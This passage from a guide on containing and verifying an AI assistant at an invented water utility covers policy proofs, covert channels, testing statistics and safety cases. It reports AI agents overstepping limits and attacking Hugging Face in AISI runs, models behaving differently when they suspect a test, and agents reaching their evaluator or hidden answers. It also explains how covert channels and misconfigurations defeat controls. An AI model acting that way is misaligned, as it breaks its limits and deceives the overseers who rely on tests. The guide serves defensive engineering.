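The utility's rule lets the assistant send labelled emails to maintenance planners, up to 20 a day. Suppose the utility wants to prove that the assistant can never email the control room's mailbox. In Cedar, the line might read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource in Group::"maintenance_planners"
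) when {
  context.labelled && context.sent_today < 20
};
```

The gateway has to supply the number of emails sent so far, because Cedar doesn't keep a count between requests. It also has to make a separate request for each recipient.

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes software that can settle such questions with a solver. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes the forbidden case as another policy, which permits any email to the control room. The question is whether a request could satisfy both policies.
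2. The software translates them into one formula. Let x be the recipient, P the group of planners, L the statement that the email has its label, n the number sent today and c the control room's mailbox. The formula is

   x ∈ P and L and n < 20 and x = c

3. The software adds facts that must hold in any real directory, such as that no group can be inside itself.
4. The solver looks for values that make everything true at once. It does not try emails one by one. It reasons about the conditions, so it covers every possible recipient, group and count.
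5. If no such values exist, no permitted email can reach the control room. If the solver finds some, the software turns them into an example that the engineer can read.

For this line, the solver finds some. The formula is true if the control room's mailbox belongs to the group of planners. It may not belong today, but the solver considers every possible membership, and an administrator could add the mailbox on any afternoon. The engineer can fix this by adding a policy that forbids the assistant to email the control room. A request now has to avoid the prohibition as well, so the formula becomes

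x ∈ P and L and n < 20 and x ≠ c and x = c

The last two conditions contradict each other, so no values can satisfy the formula. The proof holds no matter who joins the group later or what other permissions the utility adds, because a prohibition always overrides any permission.

Torlak proved in Lean that the translation is correct, so a "proved" result is reliable and every counterexample is real, provided that the solver works. The proofs took 505 hours of work, but the analysis typically took a fraction of a second per question on eight sample applications. It found possible mistakes in three of them.

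Like Progent, the analysis can also compare an old rule with a new one, which people do badly by eye. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing site into three that look equivalent. The comparison shows that the new version locks owners out of their own private photos. Mistakenly allowing too much is more dangerous. In an example from the earlier AWS article, adding a condition to an exception makes the rule look stricter but lets more requests through. The utility's control-room manager could ask for such a comparison before approving any change.

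### Proofs about the agent's own software

Recent work applies similar methods to the software around an AI model. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They treated the model as a source of arbitrary actions and proved that the framework follows its policy whatever action the model chooses. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only allow-listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it would also hold for a much more capable one.

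The proof requires every outside effect to pass through the framework, which offers just four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney warn that a general-purpose action, such as running any command, would make the guarantee almost worthless. An operator would learn little from a proof that an agent uses only the command line it was given.

They also found that a proof can succeed without showing anything about the agent's behavior. AI models wrote the specifications from a template. In one test, the template had no field for what the agent did, and a model that could read the agent's code left the closest matching field empty. The safety rule then applied to an empty list, so it was trivially true and passed every check. The utility would make the same mistake if it proved that every email to a contractor carries a label, but its software never recorded anyone as a contractor.

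*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove, before each tool call runs, that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. The agent can choose its own plan, and the operator does not have to foresee every situation. For the utility's monthly limit of £2,000, the assistant would have to prove that each order, including any fees, leaves the total within the limit.

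These proofs depend on descriptions of what the tools do. If the description of the ordering tool leaves out delivery charges, the assistant can prove that every order is within the limit even when the utility overspends. Some conditions can't be written as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues have both parties appoint an "expert", which can be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as true. The proof then shows only that the agent followed the verdict, which may be wrong.

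### What the undecidability results imply

Some well-known theorems limit what algorithms can determine about access rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents these rights as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists its rights. Commands can change the table, for instance when the owner of a file lets somebody else read it. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether some series of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. The proof builds a system in which the table imitates a computer's memory and the commands imitate a program, so that the right enters a cell that lacked it exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

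The same paper shows that the question is decidable for simpler systems, including those in which nobody can create new rows or columns. With r rows, c columns and k kinds of right, there are then at most

2^(r × c × k)

possible tables, and a computer can in principle work out which of them the commands can reach. The utility's rule has one assistant, seven permitted calls and one kind of right, which gives 2⁷ = 128 tables. The assistant cannot edit the rule, so it can reach only the table it starts with.

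A system does not have to be that rigid. seL4 lets programs create objects and pass rights on, but Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone proved that the question is still decidable for its access model. They could prove this because the designers had kept the rules for passing on rights simple.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether running any given program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the algorithm could also decide whether T stops, which no algorithm can do for every T. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the total containment of a superintelligence.

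The theorem is sound, but the conclusion is too broad. The argument applies to every general-purpose programming language, including the one inside a spreadsheet, so it is not specific to superintelligence. (Strictly, it does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but a machine with one gigabyte has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this rarely helps in practice.) More importantly, the argument is about predicting what a program will do. A reference monitor compares each request with a list, which requires no prediction and takes a fraction of a second however clever the sender is.

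A checker can also refuse anything it cannot prove safe. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one whose only mistakes are refusing safe programs. The scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues works this way, since it blocks any call that lacks a proof, even a safe one.

The result does pose a problem for an operator who makes "cause no harm" the rule and expects software to apply it perfectly, which is another reason to write rules about interfaces. But even a simple, decidable rule can fail for reasons unrelated to computability, because it may be the wrong rule or its monitor may contain a bug that a very capable system might find.

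### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could let somebody else's program work on private data and be sure that the program would not leak it. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could still leak data through a covert channel, which is a path that carries information although nobody designed it for communication. Programs that share a computer affect one another in small ways, and any effect that another program can detect could in principle carry a signal.

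A proof covers only the effects that its model includes. seL4's proof of confidentiality covers information that the kernel stores but not the timing of events, and the seL4 paper acknowledges that proofs of this type "can never be absolute". The design of Abdollahi and colleagues reduces the opportunities for covert channels without eliminating them. Noninterference proofs have the same weakness, because the two histories they compare can be identical in the model but differ in the real machine if the model leaves out an effect.

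When engineers cannot remove a covert channel, they usually try to slow it down. At one bit per second, a 128-bit password would take about two minutes to leak, but a one-gigabyte file would take about 250 years. A slow channel is therefore still a serious threat to passwords, but it poses little risk of an AI model copying itself elsewhere.

Covert channels also undermine a claim that a restricted AI system cannot communicate, or that two agents on one computer cannot coordinate, much more than a claim that the system cannot turn a valve. A valve responds to commands, so a covert signal could move it only if another program detected the signal and issued the command. Similarly, the assumption about covert channels in seL4's proofs applies to secrecy but not to the protection of data from changes. An operator can therefore make a stronger claim about protecting equipment than about protecting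 secrets.

### Where the proof stops

Suppose the utility has proved that its policy permits no email to the control room, runs Cedar in its gateway, and protects the sensor link with a one-way device. A technician then puts the gateway into a test mode, which records refusals but lets the calls through, and forgets to switch it back. The policy is still provably correct, but the gateway no longer enforces it.

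Some tools reduce the risk of wrong settings. On certain configurations, seL4 can set itself up when it starts to match a written description, with a proof that it has done so. Abdollahi and colleagues use attestation, in which the hardware certifies which software a machine started with, so that someone elsewhere can check it. But attestation does not show whether anyone has compromised the software since it started, and neither method can detect a mistake in the description itself.

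Connections added later are harder to catch because they can appear in parts of the organisation that the proof didn't cover. If a planner goes on holiday, the mail administrator might forward the planner's messages to the control room. The solver's proof that the assistant cannot address an email to the control room still holds, but the control room now receives any email the assistant sends to the planner. To catch this, the utility would have to include the forwarding rules in its model and check them whenever they change. It would still have to trust that its copy of the rules was up to date.

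The formula does not include people's reactions. Cedar can establish that an email went to a planner and carried a label, but not that the planner will keep the label when passing the request on.

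## Testing the restriction and stating the claim

A proof that the policy permits no email to the control room is little help if someone has left the gateway in test mode or forwarded a planner's messages. Tests can catch both mistakes because they use the deployed system. They can also check behavior that no formula describes, such as whether a tired engineer refuses a bad work order. But test runs without a violation can show only that violations are rare, and showing a lower rate takes more runs.

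### Four tests in order

An operator should test the barriers before giving the AI system a difficult task, because a test with an open connection can reach outsiders, as it did in AISI's 122 runs. A sensible order is:

1. Try every forbidden connection and confirm that each attempt fails.
2. Follow each route on the graph with harmless stand-ins.
3. Give the AI system hard tasks and impossible ones.
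4. Send faulty requests to the people at the checkpoints and count how many they refuse.

The connection test has to run from the AI system's own account and machine, since an engineer's laptop may have different permissions. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that operate computers, tests the boundary under the agent's identity before each run and voids the run if the isolation check fails. At the invented water utility, an engineer would try to reach the control network's addresses, the pump pages on the office network, an outside website and the control room's mailbox. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. The engineer should also try something permitted, such as opening a manual, because a disconnected machine would pass all the other checks.

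For the route test, an engineer takes the assistant's place, sends the worst requests its tools allow, and follows each one as far as it goes. To avoid doing harm, the utility can use the number of a valve that doesn't exist, connect a spare controller to a lamp instead of a pump, and agree with a supplier that a certain part number means a test. If the lamp comes on and nobody had a chance to refuse, the route has no checkpoint. The test can also find arrows missing from the graph, for instance if an email to a planner reaches the control room.

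The utility should only then run the assistant itself, in a copy of the office with the stand-ins still in place. The tests should include near-impossible tasks as well as ordinary ones, because AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The utility could ask the assistant to get a leak repaired tonight after it has used up its ten work orders, or to explain a drop in pressure when the readings are missing. In both cases, the assistant should say that it can't. Testers should count the attempts that the gateway blocks as well as any that get through, since a blocked attempt shows what the assistant might do if the gateway failed. They should also keep the marking scheme out of the assistant's reach. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering problems, warns that an agent that can reach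 its evaluator could use it to grade itself.

To test the people, a supervisor slips faulty work orders into the duty engineer's queue, ideally late in a busy shift, and withdraws any that the engineer approves. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. If the duty engineers refuse 18 out of 20, that matches the 90% in the earlier checkpoint arithmetic, but the sample is so small that they could be missing anywhere from about 1% to 32% of faulty orders.

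### What a clean record supports

Suppose the assistant completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. With 122 clean runs, the bound is about 2.4%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

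An assistant that raises ten work orders a day raises about 2,500 in a working year. If each order carries the same risk as a test run, a violation rate of 2.4% would produce about 60 violations a year, and 122 clean runs do not rule out that rate.

A single violation increases the number of runs needed to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying AI control policies, needs only about 45 clean runs to support a limit of 5% with 90% confidence. It also notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

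The rule assumes that testers notice every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of an AI agent. A tester who reads only the agent's final report may miss that it tried to reach a forbidden address halfway through the task.

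The way people report a result can also make it seem to support more than it does. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines what AI developers publish and points out that "0%" may not mean exactly zero if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or a rounding rule. A published number may also count something other than what readers expect. In one developer's report, a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. The utility should therefore report "no violations in 122 runs", describe how it chose the tasks, and state whether blocked attempts counted.

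### Ten violating runs in 122

AISI's own result was ten violating runs in 122, a rate of 8.2% with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, ten or more violating runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would ten or fewer if it were 14.6%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the real uncertainty is greater.

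The overall rate also depends on the mix of models AISI tested, because their rates differed widely. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no violations in 44 runs in total, but their combined rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

One confirmed violation refutes a claim that a system cannot do something, however rare such violations are. For claims about rates, a clean test is weaker evidence when the harm in question is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a clean test of 520 prompts with a single harmful answer. The clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the harmful answer on whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, but the harmful answer carries 1.7 times as much as the clean test on whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

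Kaur also shows that a well-chosen test can replace thousands of ordinary ones. A test provides more evidence when its results differ more between safe and unsafe systems. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses in an ordinary test for a rare harm. The connection test separates the two cases almost completely, because an attempt to open a forbidden address will nearly always succeed if the connection is open and fail if it is closed. An afternoon of such attempts may provide more evidence for the utility's claim about its pumps than months of watching the assistant behave well.

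### Why a result may not carry over

A test result supports a prediction only if it meets Kaur's three conditions: there were enough runs, the test resembled real use, and the system passed because of some general property rather than because it had learned to pass the test. Extra runs help only with the first condition.

The prediction can fail with a new model even if nothing else changes, as the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. It can also fail with a new task. AISI's 8.2% comes from agents told to attack, so it is a poor estimate for an office assistant. Similarly, 122 uneventful summaries of pump readings don't show what the assistant would do if a water main burst.

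A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert behaviour more common, and adding reasoning about being in a test made it less common. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found a similar pattern without altering the models' reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Tests that a model recognises may therefore underestimate how often it would act unsafely in use.

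Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one *SayDo* episode, a model noted that refusing might be correct, guessed that it was being tested on pouring a liquid, and poured it. *models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the effect depends on what the model thinks the environment is for. Reading the model's reasoning won't settle how suspicion affected a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that what models learn about tests in training may make them safer even when they write nothing about being tested. It also cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. An operator therefore can't correct a test result by adding a few percentage points. The connection and route tests avoid the problem because people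 make the attempts, and whether a connection is closed doesn't depend on what the model suspects.

A system in use also gets more attempts than it had in testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step ten times out of ten. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. The accounts that agents left behind in the AISI runs were progress of this kind. The utility should therefore clear whatever the assistant has stored between sessions, or count its attempts as if it kept its progress. Both limits assume that the agent's chance at each step is no higher in use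 than in testing, which the test does not check.

### No access and not able

People call a restricted system safe either because it has no access to the equipment or because it isn't able to do the harm. The distinction between these two grounds goes back to an early framework for AI safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps: define the system and its setting, list the unacceptable outcomes, justify the assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, assess each part, and assess how the parts interact.

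They also sorted the possible arguments into four categories, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that it is secure (deference). "It has no access" is a control argument, and "it is not able" is an inability argument.

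The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous task stops holding as models improve. In 2026, the evidence that leading models could not get through a simulated industrial network was out of date after about a month. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, for example by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails those too is probably further from being able to do the real one. The margin can shrink quickly, so somebody has to keep measuring it.

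Lack of access lasts longer than lack of ability, because even a better model cannot send a signal through a cable that isn't there. The restriction still depends on the barrier, though, and a software barrier may fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The argument from isolation also contains an inability claim. As Clymer and colleagues define the argument, the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels and is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome through them. The utility's wiring can support the first part. The second part depends on whether the assistant is persuasive enough to talk a duty engineer into closing the wrong valve, so the utility has to reconsider it with every new model.

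Clymer and colleagues rated isolation strong on practicality and on the confidence it could provide, but weak on scalability, although one heading in their appendix rates its scalability as moderate. They considered it weak because most mental work requires contact with the world, so an isolated system cannot do most of the jobs that people would want from a very capable one. Their reason was not that a clever system would break out.

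### A safety case for the water utility

Current templates, such as those of Lee and colleagues, build a safety case from claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The templates also require the writer to state how good the evidence is and which events will trigger a new check. Many published safety cases leave these out, and at most 10% of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect their claims to monitoring after deployment.

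The invented utility could make two claims. The test results in this table are invented too.

| | Direct commands | Work orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant cannot command pumps or valves directly | No crew receives a work order from the assistant unless the duty engineer has approved it |
| Argument | Data can only leave the control network, and no permitted tool reaches the equipment another way | The work-order software releases an order only with a single-use approval |
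| Evidence | An engineer inspected the one-way device and tried 60 forbidden connections from the assistant's account, and all of them failed; no route test lit the lamp | The software released none of 40 unapproved test orders; the engineers refused 18 of 20 faulty ones |
| Assumptions | Nobody has added a link since the inspection, and no program copies the assistant's output to a controller | The engineers see the original readings and have time to read them |
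| Remaining risk | A supplier's connection that nobody knows about | Engineers may miss up to 32% of faulty orders, and a planner may retype the assistant's request under their own name |

The runs on hard tasks don't appear in the table, because neither claim requires the assistant to behave well. Those runs help the utility judge how often the barriers will have to stop the assistant, and therefore how much to spend on them.

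The claim "cannot command pumps directly" is acceptable because it names an action and a route, so an engineer can try to disprove it. No set of tests could establish the claim "cannot affect the water supply", because it covers every route, including emails, wrong seals and reassuring reports about corroding mains. That claim is also false. The utility bought the assistant to help find leaks, and a crew affects the supply when it closes a valve to repair one.

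*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, shows how to limit a claim to its evidence. An audit found that agents could reach the hidden answers, so the paper no longer counts its first set of results as positive evidence. For the later runs, it claims only that the agents' file systems did not contain the answers. The instructions told the agents to make no network calls, but the paper states that the runs were not isolated from the network.

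An operator who wants to cover indirect effects can claim that things are no worse than before. Lee and colleagues made this claim about an AI system that replaced one of two people scoring government tenders. On 200 artificial tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but it is consistent with their claim. The utility could similarly compare wrong valve closures before and after introducing the assistant, although these may be so rare that a fair comparison takes years.

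People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the evaluators read both. A small utility could ask a control-room operator who had no part in buying the assistant to spend a few days writing a risk case.

### What reopens the case

The evidence in a safety case describes the system as it was when tested. AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The utility can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes will require it to review its safety case.

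| Change | What it may undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | The list of routes | The graph, then all four tests |
| A new model or version | Anything learned from the old model's behaviour | The hard tasks and the test of the engineers |
| A new supplier, or a supplier that automates its ordering | The checkpoint at the supplier's end | The route test for orders |
| A new network link | The claim about direct commands | The connection and route tests |

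A new model is the easiest change to miss, because the supplier may update the model without asking the utility. Lee and colleagues warn that such updates undermine evidence about the earlier version. The utility should ask for a fixed version, or at least for a contract that requires notice of updates. Either way, the connection test is easy enough to run every night.

Between reviews, someone has to watch for signs that the restriction is failing. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tracking how often an agent breaks policy and how often a supervisor has to step in. The utility should also look for refused requests that come back through another tool, emails without their label, and traffic from the assistant's machine that bypassed the gateway.

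A fall in refusals is harder to interpret. If the duty engineer hasn't refused an order for a month, the assistant may have improved or the engineer may have stopped reading. Sending the engineer a few faulty test orders will show which. A log with no blocked attempts may be broken.

These signs help only if someone acts on them. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), OpenAI reported detecting unauthorised internet access by its models as early as late May, more than a month before the models attacked Hugging Face. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors monitor systems continuously and revoke approval as soon as new evidence invalidates the safety case. At the utility, the person on duty would need the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting.

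### The cost of keeping it

Operators loosen restrictions because they interfere with work, but the interference can be small when a task comes with everything it needs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project that trains programming agents, blocked all outbound network traffic during its tests, which made a few tasks impossible to grade. After excluding those and a few with unrelated defects, the project could still use 483 of the 500 problems in one benchmark and all 731 in another.

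Office work depends more on contact with other people. At the utility, staff have to save manuals for the assistant, and its work orders wait for the duty engineer. Its warning about a burst main may go unread in a planner's inbox until morning, in which case the restriction makes the flooding worse. As models improve, the restricted assistant falls further behind what an unrestricted one could do, so the temptation to loosen the rule grows.

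Staff who find the rule too slow will work around it, perhaps by pasting the assistant's suggestions into their own emails or lending it a password for one evening. The utility should therefore record the problems the restriction causes and fix the worst ones openly. For the night-time leak, it could add a tool that shows one fixed warning on a control-room screen, and reopen the case to check that tool. If a manager grants a temporary exception, the software should cancel it automatically, because staff are likely to forget once the leak is under control.
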